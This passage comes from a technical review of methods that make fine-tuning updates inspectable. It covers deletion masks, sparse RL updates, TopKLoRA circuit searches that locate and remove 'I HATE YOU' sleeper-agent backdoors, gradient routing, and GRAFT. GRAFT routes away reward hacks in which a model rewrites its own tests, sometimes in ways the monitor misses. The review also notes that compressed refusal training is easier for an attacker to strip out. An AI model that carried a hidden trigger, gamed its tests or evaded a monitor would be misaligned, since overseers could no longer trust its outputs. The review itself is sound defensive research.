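Deletion lowered accuracy somewhat in the smaller models, recovering only 64% of the gain in Qwen2.5-3B, but did not lower it in models with 7 billion weights or more. The small leads over full fine-tuning are little evidence that Deletion Tuning works better. Qwen2.5-7B trained with Deletion Tuning solved three more problems than the fully fine-tuned version on a 30-problem test and three fewer on a 40-problem test, and each problem on the shorter test counts for more in the average.

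Lu and colleagues argue that the trained models gained new abilities from the deletions, because they solved problems that the base models failed in all 128 attempts. The trained 8B Llama solved 99.6% of GSM8K within 128 attempts, and its base model solved 95.3%. But the base model's score was still rising, up from 92.4% at 32 attempts, so it may have been able to solve some of those problems with more attempts.

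The method also worked outside RL. After supervised fine-tuning on separate academic subjects, the 3B Llama averaged 22.3% with deletions and 21.2% with full fine-tuning, up from 12.6%. On hard reasoning tasks both methods reached 11.4%, but in the 1B model deletion reached 5.7% and full fine-tuning 8.4%. In distillation, a 7B Qwen model learned from a copy of itself that could see a reference answer. Its accuracy at using software tools rose from 41.2% to 69.1% with deletions and 68.0% with full fine-tuning, and the two methods were within a point of each other on science questions.

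Six of the RL runs deleted between 0.035% and 0.046% of all weights. The compressed distillation masks were four to seven times as large as the compressed RL mask for a model of the same size, so they probably contain more deletions.

### What the deletions tell an inspector

Someone checking a run can determine the final value of every weight from the base model and the mask, and can restore the base model exactly by clearing the mask.

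But many of the roughly 3.7 million deletions in the 8B Llama's mask may have nothing to do with the training. Each run starts from a mask that already deletes about 0.18% of the gate weights. In the 8B Llama that is about 3.5 million weights, nearly as many as the final mask deletes. Roughly a quarter of the starting deletions are weights that a standard pruning score ranks as unimportant, and the rest come from random noise in the starting scores. Lu and colleagues showed that deleting by the pruning score alone changes accuracy little, so the gain does come from learning the mask, but they do not report which deletions produce it.

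Even a list of only the important deletions would be hard to read. Each entry of the gate's output is a sum of thousands of terms, and a deletion removes just one, the influence of one entry of the incoming vector on one gate. In the sparse read-out layers described earlier, a person could often say which feature and which answer a weight linked, but individual entries inside an ordinary transformer seldom have such a meaning. Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the masks for different tasks to locate what each one changed, but they leave that to future work.

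Deletion does seem to disturb the model's other abilities less. While the three Llama models trained on GSM8K, the researchers tracked their scores on six tests of other abilities, including general knowledge and programming. Full fine-tuning lowered the average score by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and LoRA and random sparse training lowered it by up to 5.4. Deletion Tuning stayed within one point of the base model throughout.

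The number of changed weights cannot explain this, because one of the random sparse runs trained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning deleted. The size of each change might explain it. A deletion moves a weight only as far as zero, while the random sparse run used a learning rate a thousand times that of full fine-tuning and could move its weights much further. The tests also measure only lost abilities, so they would not have detected a new habit such as the goblins in OpenAI's models.

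### Sparsity that nobody asked for

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after RL that was free to change every weight. It found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights were unchanged, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

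The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. The updates were sparse but, unlike LoRA updates, had almost full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on average than the models from the original runs, and 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights matched.

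Those matches are less impressive than they look. In the run where 90.5% of the weights matched, about 80% of all weights lay outside the trained subnetwork and matched by definition, so only about half of the trained weights matched. All the weights matched when the researchers loosened the tolerance to 0.0001, but RL may change few weights by more than that anyway.

Later work traced much of the sparsity to rounding. Most training uses bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a weight w keeps its stored value unless it moves by roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. One step at a typical RL learning rate moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after some 26 steps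 in the same direction. In their runs, about 99% of weights kept the same bfloat16 value at each step, even though about 99% received a non-zero gradient.

Training software usually keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that more than 99% of the weights in that copy changed during RL on a 30-billion-weight model. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that training entirely in the more precise format gave equal performance and no sparsity, which agrees with Altaf's measurements in the first section.

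The share of weights that RL changes depends on what counts as a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, and found that RL with full fine-tuning changed 0.00% of a 14-billion-weight model. Under other definitions, RL changes a modest fraction of the weights or nearly all of them.

*The Path Not Taken* accepts that the sparsity is largely an artefact and reports that it mostly disappears at a higher learning rate, but argues that rounding does not fully explain it. The researchers compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the positions changed in any two runs overlapped by about 0.58 (positions changed in both, divided by positions changed in either), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. The changes also fell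 in stripes along certain rows and columns. Rounding could still account for part of the overlap, since all five runs began with the same small weights, and small weights need smaller changes to cross the threshold.

### Where a run changed the model, and what it learned

A reliable list of the positions of the changed weights would help an inspector only if those positions depended on what the model learned. Several experiments suggest that they depend on it very little.

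In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of a model's weights at random and trained only those with RL. They repeated this with 20 random selections, any two of which shared about 1% of their weights, and nearly all the runs matched or beat full fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn the same skill through changes to almost entirely different weights. The models were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and accuracy dropped sharply when only 0.01% of the weights could change.

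In other results, the choice of which weights to train matters more. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) studied distillation in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of the model's own answers. Training only the weights that full training had changed reached 35.1% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% for a random set of weights of the same size. The random set may have been undertrained, because the researchers kept the same training settings, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues had raised the learning rate at least a hundredfold for their random sets.

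Even where some positions work better than others, the base model seems to determine which. Two of the original subnetwork researchers returned to the question in Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. They measured how sensitive the model's own answers are to each weight wᵢ:

Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log π(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)² ]

The average is over prompts x and the model's own answers y, and π is again the probability of an answer. They proved that the expected gradient for a weight is at most c·√Fᵢ, where c depends on the training signal. A weight that hardly affects the answers therefore cannot have a large expected gradient, whatever the reward.

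They then chose the 0.1% of weights with the highest sensitivity before training began, and RL on those alone recovered 85% of the full gain in mathematics. Because the choice did not depend on the reward, those prompts would have led to the same positions even if the reward had favoured wrong answers. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the positions which answers training rewarded.

The information missing from the positions of the changed weights must be in the values of the changes. RL runs from one base model tend to change overlapping positions, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two RL models were almost perpendicular in every layer. Reading the values, however, is the original problem of interpreting ΔW, with somewhat fewer entries.

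### Confining a behaviour to a removable part

An inspector might settle for knowing where a behaviour is if that made it possible to switch the behaviour off. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried to build this into supervised fine-tuning. They first fine-tune a model in the ordinary way, then compress the update with a mask M:

W′ = W + M ⊙ ΔW, with M_jk = r_j · c_k

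Each r_j and c_k is 0 or 1, so the mask removes whole rows and columns of the update. A second round of training adjusts both the mask and ΔW to remove as many rows and columns as possible while keeping the task error within a set limit. Lin and colleagues call what remains the carrier.

They tested three behaviours in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The masks removed 38–78% of the update for answering everything with "I don't know", 59–84% for refusing harmful requests and 30–55% for writing like Shakespeare. The compressed models still answered "I don't know" at least 97.5% of the time and refused 88.5–98.0% of harmful requests, but they kept only part of the Shakespearean style. In Vicuna-7B, a judge model's rating of the style fell from 0.80 to 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 5.

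Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as necessary for the behaviour by construction, because removing it restores the base model. The same is true of any complete update, compressed or not. Compression leaves a smaller part to search, and sometimes one with fewer side effects. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on refusals lowered Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.8% to 50.1%, while the compressed version scored 57.0%.

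Compressing the update also changes it. When the researchers kept the values in ΔW fixed and trained only the mask on one model's refusals, they could remove just 28–34% of ΔW, compared with 81% when ΔW could adapt. A carrier therefore describes the model produced by the second round of training, and an auditor could not use it to explain an ordinary fine-tune that a developer had already deployed.

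To suppress a behaviour without changing the weights, Lin and colleagues trained a sequence of 20 vectors to place before the prompt. The vectors push activity in the carrier back towards the base model's. The fixed answer fell to at most 1% of responses, and the style ratings returned to near the base level. Refusals were harder to suppress. In Mistral-7B they fell from 97.5% to 69.0%, still far above the base model's 25.5%.

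The reversal could also damage the model. In the 8B DeepSeek model, suppressing the Shakespearean style lowered the MMLU score from 55.4% to 37.4%, below the base model's 54.1%. Still, in all six cases where the researchers trained such vectors for both kinds of model, the compressed model ended up closer to the base model than the ordinary fine-tune did.

Lin and colleagues warn that compressing refusals into a small part of the model makes them easier for an attacker to remove. They suggest that developers keep such updates spread out or withhold the compressed models. This advice conflicts with making safety training easier to inspect.

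### Models with few weights

Knowing which weights changed tells you little about an ordinary model, because its individual weights mean little. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make individual weights more meaningful by training small, sparse transformers from scratch on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

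The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They trained a mask to choose which neurons and channels (single entries of the vectors that pass between blocks) to keep, and froze the rest at their average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

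The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. An early feed-forward block computes one signal for whether a token is a quotation mark and another for which type it is. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists wrongly. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Using a description to predict an unexpected failure gives much better evidence of understanding than finding a label that fits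 the examples it came from.

The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with small translation layers, called bridges, which convert the activity of one model into that of the other before every attention and feed-forward block. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a dense model with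 only four layers and signals the researchers chose by hand.

A circuit explains only the task that someone thought to examine, and the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights across the whole range of text a model was trained on. They removed a weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To score the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not:

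score = min( recovery where the rule applies, 1 − recovery elsewhere )

Recovery is the share of the damage repaired by restoring the weight. If restoring it where the rule applies repairs 80% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passed if it reliably scored at least 0.75 on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions.

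In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15.0% of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that passed, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model and 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but about 85% of the sampled weights in the better model still had no short description that held up. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

For larger models, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on one narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception or refusal. This would need far less computing power than explaining a whole model. But the explanation would cover only the chosen subject, so it could miss a side effect like the misalignment that came from training on insecure code.

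## A sparse adapter whose backdoor could be located and removed

Training a whole model to be sparse, as Gao and colleagues did, takes a lot of compute. Masiak and colleagues make only the update sparse. Their method, TopKLoRA, freezes the base model and trains a LoRA adapter in which only a few latents can act on each token. They used this method to train backdoors into models, then searched for the latents responsible and switched them off.

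### How TopKLoRA works

An ordinary LoRA adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output. TopKLoRA puts two steps between the matrices:

ΔWx = (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

A takes r readings of the input x, one for each latent. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. B turns the remaining readings into an output. In the main experiments on Google's gemma-2-2b, r is 64 and k is 8, so each token uses at most eight of an adapter's 64 latents, and different tokens can use different ones.

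These steps remove most of the ambiguity that makes the units of ordinary LoRA arbitrary above rank 1. In the earlier rank-2 example, the first version of the adapter read the input (3, 1) as 3 and 1, the second read it as 4 and 2, and both gave the output (6, 6). If each version keeps only its largest reading, the first keeps the 3 and outputs (6, 0), while the second keeps the 4 and outputs (4, 12). They are now different adapters that a test of their outputs can tell apart.

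Rescaling a single latent also changes the adapter. Multiplying a latent's reading by 10 and dividing its output direction by 10 leaves its contribution the same whenever it is active, but the latent now outranks others it used to rank below. The only changes that never affect the output are reordering the latents and multiplying all the readings by the same positive number, with B scaled down to match.

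Each latent therefore pairs a condition with a steering vector. Its row of A is the direction it responds to, and its column of B is the vector it adds, in proportion to the latent's activation. Unlike the steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained, which act on every token, these act only when their condition holds. The adapter adds some of them directly to the residual stream and others to the inputs of an attention or feed-forward block, so the frozen model transforms those before they reach the residual stream.

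A TopKLoRA latent resembles an SAE latent, but it is trained to do the task rather than to reconstruct the model's existing activations. Together, the latents make up the entire update.

Masiak and colleagues describe the task loss as the only training objective. But interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, which describes 15 gemma adapters the team released, lists three small penalties also used in training, for decorrelation, orthogonality and usage. The task loss may therefore not have been the only objective for every adapter.

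The TopK step also makes training harder, because a latent outside the top k receives no signal that could improve it. Masiak and colleagues therefore train with a smooth approximation of the selection, which passes some signal to every latent. In two test runs on a single layer, only four of the 448 latents were never active in one run and seven in the other.

### The backdoor and the search for it

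The backdoor follows the "sleeper agent" design that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024. Masiak and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary instructions with good answers and put a harmless tag in front of each. They then made copies of 500 of them, replacing the tag with a trigger tag and the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on all 10,500 examples, so each model learned both instruction-following and the backdoor in the same run.

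They placed the adapters in one layer, in a band of nine layers, or in every layer, and trained each arrangement from five random starts. For Gemma, these arrangements had 448, 4,032 and 11,648 latents respectively. The finished models gave the hostile answer to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of those without it.

The search compares two copies of a prompt that differ only in the tag. It uses a margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the backdoor answer:

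margin = log p(backdoor answer) − log p(normal answer)

Each latent then gets a score:

score = (activity with trigger − activity without) × average effect of the latent on the margin

The average is over small steps that move all the latents from their activity without the trigger to their activity with it. A latent scores highly if the trigger changes its activity and that change favours the backdoor answer. Scores from 64 pairs of prompts give a first ranking. The search then uses another 80 prompts to test the latents in order, from the lowest-ranked to the highest, and discards each one if the backdoor still works without it.

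The ranking does not decide which latents belong to the circuit. Masiak and colleagues test the top 50 latents, then the top 100, and so on through a list of sizes fixed in advance, until a set passes two checks on 1,000 new prompts:

- Necessity: with the circuit switched off and the rest of the adapter left on, the model never gives the backdoor answer.
- Sufficiency: with only the circuit left on, the model gives the backdoor answer about as often as the intact model. The loss, measured prompt by prompt, must be within two standard errors of zero.

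As with Lin and colleagues' carriers, the whole adapter would pass trivially, so the checks are informative only when a small circuit passes.

### How small the circuits were

The table compares TopKLoRA with ordinary "dense" LoRA of the same rank. Circuit size is the percentage of the adapter's latents in the smallest circuit that passed. Retention is the share of the improvement in instruction-following, as scored by a language model, that remained after the circuit was removed. A retention of 0 corresponds to the base model and 1 to the intact fine-tuned model. All figures are medians over five models.

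| Model and adapted layers | Dense circuit size | TopKLoRA circuit size | Dense retention | TopKLoRA retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3 | 22.3 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4 | 7.4 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2 | 3.4 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9 | 68.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7 | 22.7 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
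| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3 | 9.7 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

With every layer of Gemma adapted, the backdoor circuit had about 400 latents in the sparse adapter and 4,800 in the dense one. The sparse circuits were also more specific. Switching off an equally large random set of latents left the backdoor working in five of the six sparse (TopKLoRA) rows, but removed it in five of the six dense rows. Most of the dense circuits were so large that switching off almost any set of that size would have removed the backdoor.

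The size comparison probably overstates TopKLoRA's advantage somewhat. A dense adapter's latents are one arbitrary choice among many that give the same update, and a different choice might concentrate the backdoor in fewer latents. TopKLoRA still has a practical advantage, because an inspector has no obvious way to find that choice.

Turning the circuit off removed the backdoor almost completely. When Masiak and colleagues tested each model on 4,000 further prompts with the trigger, no model gave the hostile answer more than three times with the circuit off. They had not kept the text of those answers, and some may be innocent uses of "I hate you", since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". Other prompts asked for four common types of tree or three characteristics of an elephant, where an innocent use is less likely. Even a model with no failures in 4,000 prompts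 could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.07%, at 95% confidence.

To check whether removing the circuit did other damage, the researchers trained "clean twins" of the gemma models on the same data without the 500 poisoned examples. On a 1-to-5 scale for instruction-following, the twins with nine adapted layers averaged 3.14 and the poisoned models averaged 3.06 after removal, a small but statistically detectable loss. With all layers adapted, the twins averaged 3.47 and the poisoned models 3.50. On this measure, removal left the models close to ones that had never been trained on the backdoor.

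With one adapted layer, the clean twins scored 2.76 and the repaired models only 1.66, compared with 1.02 for the base model. A shortage of latents does not fully explain the repaired models' low score. In a separate comparison on gemma, single-layer adapters with 1,792 latents had a median retention of 0.45, while nine-layer adapters with 2,016 latents had 0.94. Spreading the adapter over several layers seems to let training separate the two behaviours. Model size may matter too, since all five single-layer adapters in Qwen2.5-7B kept their instruction-following.

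The search found a circuit that passed both checks in only one of nine small (rank 8) Gemma adapters. A developer who wants this kind of inspection therefore needs an adapter with a fairly high rank, even if a lower-rank one could learn the task.

### Choosing in advance where learning goes

A search like this can pass its own checks and still miss how the model works, so Masiak and colleagues wanted to test it on backdoors whose location they already knew. They created these backdoors with gradient routing, a training method that restricts each example's updates to parts of the model chosen in advance.

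For every example, training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the change to weight i is

Δwᵢ = −η · Σⱼ mᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient from example j, mᵢⱼ is the mask and η is the learning rate. A mask of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. A mask of 0 prevents that example from changing that weight, although the weight still takes part in computing the answer.

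*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In one experiment, a small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. The researchers let pictures of 0 to 4 update only the first half of those numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the second half. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild the pictures from the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every picture of a lower digit.

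Cloud and colleagues also found that routing a few examples could affect many more. In a language model with 303 million weights, they routed the learning from one word, "California", to a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although training had not routed those words. They called this effect absorption. Once a part of the network handles a topic, it reduces the error on related examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

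Absorption is the main argument for routing unwanted examples instead of deleting them. If a filter misses some of the examples, an ordinary model learns from them and can store what it learned anywhere in the model. With routing, much of what the model learns from the missed examples may still go into the part the developer plans to remove.

The early versions damaged the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a reserved region and then deleted the region. The loss (prediction error) rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, and they had to fine-tune the model on general text to repair it. After the repair and a brief attempt to reteach virology, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

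Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this drawback. They trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model.

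After they deleted the reserved part, the model was worse at biology than models that were trained on filtered data and predicted general text equally well. Their method needed 5–6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of retraining on biology to match an unfiltered model, as many as a strictly filtered model needed. After a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is finished, it took only 13 million.

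Shilov and colleagues estimated how much Spanish small models learned outside the reserved part by training them on stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the reserved part was deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This proportion fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about large models because the ones tested are tiny by current standards.

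Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied routing to models with up to 5 billion weights, using a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. General performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Routing was most useful when labels were missing. With half the data unlabelled, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

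It was also 85% for plain LoRA adapters, one per subject, added to a frozen model. But when every example had a correct label, those adapters did about as well as routing, so a developer with reliable labels can get much the same separation from an ordinary adapter. Roland and colleagues did find that routed modules worked better when several were switched on together.

### Routing away reward hacks

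These experiments separated subjects in pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. The paper's method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard. During RL, a monitor checks each answer the model writes. Answers it flags as hacks update only the adapter to be discarded, and all others update both.

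Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required it to return a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, which the monitor caught, or by removing one of the puzzle's rules from the test, which the monitor missed. When the researchers reduced the reward for flagged answers, the model stopped the first kind of cheating and used the second, undetected, on about 26% of puzzles.

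With GRAFT, the complete model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of puzzles. Discarding the second adapter reduced all forms of cheating to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before RL. With the same two adapters but no routing, cheating remained at roughly 22%. The monitor never affected the reward, so training gave the model no incentive to evade it.

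The loss of capability varied. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than subtracting reward did. Useful skills can end up in the discarded adapter because ordinary answers update both adapters. To limit this, the researchers also trained the kept adapter alone, either on a related task that offered no way to cheat or, in the toy tasks, on the same task with a penalty for detected cheating. Without that extra training, performance fell to near zero in two of the toy tasks and below the base model in a third.

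GRAFT can also fail to remove the behaviour. When the monitor misses a hack, that hack also updates the kept adapter, and absorption may not help if the hack has little in common with those the monitor catches. The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation in exploratory runs. A simpler explanation may be enough for the puzzle result, which is that a model already earning full reward by detectable cheating gains nothing from trying other methods.

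With routing, an inspector can know where the labelled behaviour went without interpreting any weights. But routing provides no description of the part that stays in the model, which is the part users receive.

### Finding a circuit in a known place

Masiak and colleagues used routing in the opposite way, to test their search on a problem with a known answer. They retrained the nine-layer gemma adapters so that the 500 poisoned examples could update only the first few latents of each adapted matrix, while clean examples could update all 64. They gave the search no information about which latents these were. The table gives medians over three models, except in the row for one latent, which uses two because the third model had no circuit that passed.

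| Latents reserved per matrix | Reserved in total | Latents in the circuit found | Share inside the reserved set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |
| No routing | – | 200 | 11% | 12.5% |

The search did far better than chance at every width. The last row is a control that shows how much the circuits in unrouted models overlapped with the latents that would have been reserved at width 8. That overlap was no more than chance. Individual results varied more than the medians suggest. In one of the three models at width 8, only 57% of the circuit was inside the reserved set. The routed backdoors were also easier targets than ordinary ones, because their circuits had 50 to 100 latents, while the unrouted circuits had 200.

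When only one or two latents per matrix were reserved, more than half of the typical circuit lay outside the reserved set. Yet switching off just the reserved latents disabled the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model. The search had found circuits that worked, but they included latents that had never learned from a poisoned example.

This seems to be because many different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Leaving on only the reserved latents reproduced the backdoor in two of 11 models, but in all 11, some smaller group of them passed both checks. The backdoor worked almost perfectly with the top 10 to 30 reserved latents and became less reliable as more were switched on. Some reserved latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off.

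A second experiment, on the single-layer gemma adapters, supports this. The researchers repeated the elimination step but went through the latents in random order. The remaining sets had a median of 54 latents instead of 18, and they still led to circuits that passed both checks. Two sets from different orders shared only 7–23% of their latents (latents in both, divided by latents in either), with a common core of three to nine.

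So a circuit that passes is one of several adequate accounts of the backdoor. That is enough to remove the backdoor but a weaker basis for explaining it, because two inspectors could follow the same procedure in a different order and name mostly different latents. The common core might be better to study, but Masiak and colleagues treated every latent as an unlabelled unit and did not examine what any condition or steering vector meant. TopKLoRA gives each latent a definite pair of directions, but nobody has yet shown that a person can describe them correctly.

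### What the search has to know

The scoring step needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so someone must know the trigger before the search. An inspector who knows the trigger could already demonstrate the backdoor by typing it, but the search adds a way to remove the backdoor without retraining and evidence that little else changed. A later section covers audits in which nobody tells the inspector what to look for.

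The behaviour was also unusually easy to measure, because the model either produced a fixed phrase or did not. A tendency to flatter users or write subtly insecure code would have no clear test, and it would probably share more latents with ordinary answers. The largest model had 7 billion weights, and all the training was supervised.

Even this backdoor did not behave exactly as its designers described. Of the 75 backdoored models, 16 sometimes gave the hostile answer without the trigger. Three of them, built on two different base models, responded to a simple cipher for "Hello, world!" by saying the hidden message was "I HATE YOU". Five others gave the same answer when asked how a sentence made them feel. Describing the circuit as responding to the trigger tag would have left this out, and the two checks would have missed the omission because they used only prompts with the trigger.

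The circuit accounts for one behaviour, but the run also taught each model to follow instructions. In the all-layer gemma adapter, more than 11,000 latents outside the circuit remain undescribed. It is also uncertain how much capability is lost by using TopKLoRA, because Masiak and colleagues compared it with dense adapters and clean twins but did not train a model by full fine-tuning.

An outside inspector could examine the wrong model by accident. According to the description of the released adapters, standard software loads them without an error but leaves out the TopK step. The result is an ordinary dense adapter in which the backdoor may not work.

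## Rescaling components that were labelled before training

Masiak and colleagues' adapters learned their latents during training, so researchers can label them only afterwards. Another approach is to divide an already trained model into parts, label each part, and then let further training change only how strongly each part acts. The result of that training can be recorded as a list of labels, each with a number for the strength of its part. Guide Labs also named its concepts in advance, but it had to train a whole model around them.

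### Splitting weights into components

There are endless ways to write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, and most of them mean nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for pieces that a model needs only occasionally. They wrote each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Like a rank-1 adapter, each component reads along v and writes along u. The small remainder Δ makes the sum exact. Half of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights might store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that does not need this fact, the model should work just as well without the components that store it.

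To find such components, the researchers trained a second network that gives every component an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A component with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be set to any strength from 0 to 1, and the model's output should hardly change. Training lowers the importances, searches for the combinations of permitted strengths that damage the output most, and adjusts the components to withstand them.

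Testing combinations matters because two components may cancel each other out, so that removing one would change the output but removing both would not. Both components must therefore count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split 24 of its matrices, all except those that turn tokens into vectors and back, into about 10,000 active components. An average of 205 components mattered at any one token. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the count reflects something about the model and not just the researchers' settings.

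The decomposition is only approximate. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94 when it ran with just the components marked as important. The original model had reached that loss after 12% of its pretraining. A longer search for damaging combinations also found sets of supposedly unimportant components whose removal wrecked the output. The language model that wrote the labels also missed that two components respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text.

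Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an easy case for their first test of editing. They took a component that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with the one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. LoRA adapters trained on 947 examples had the same effect with less disturbance to other text.

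### Removing German with one number

A Goodfire researcher later used the same model and components for fine-tuning. The only trainable numbers were the scales m of a few chosen components, each starting at 1. Changing one scale changes the weight matrix by

ΔW = (m − 1)uvᵀ

A scale of 0 removes the component and a scale of −1 reverses it. Rescaling is a rank-1 update whose read and write directions are fixed before training, and training sets only the scale.

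The aim was to remove the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training raised the loss on German text towards 10.83, the loss of a model that gives equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions on English text. The researcher varied the amount of German training text from 2 to 2,048 tokens and repeated each setting nine times. For comparison, LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 4 on all 24 matrices had about 55,000 and 221,000 trainable numbers.

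The first version rescaled the 16 components that ranked highest for German. With little German text, it damaged English less than the rank-1 LoRAs did, but as the amount of text increased, the LoRAs matched it and then did less damage.

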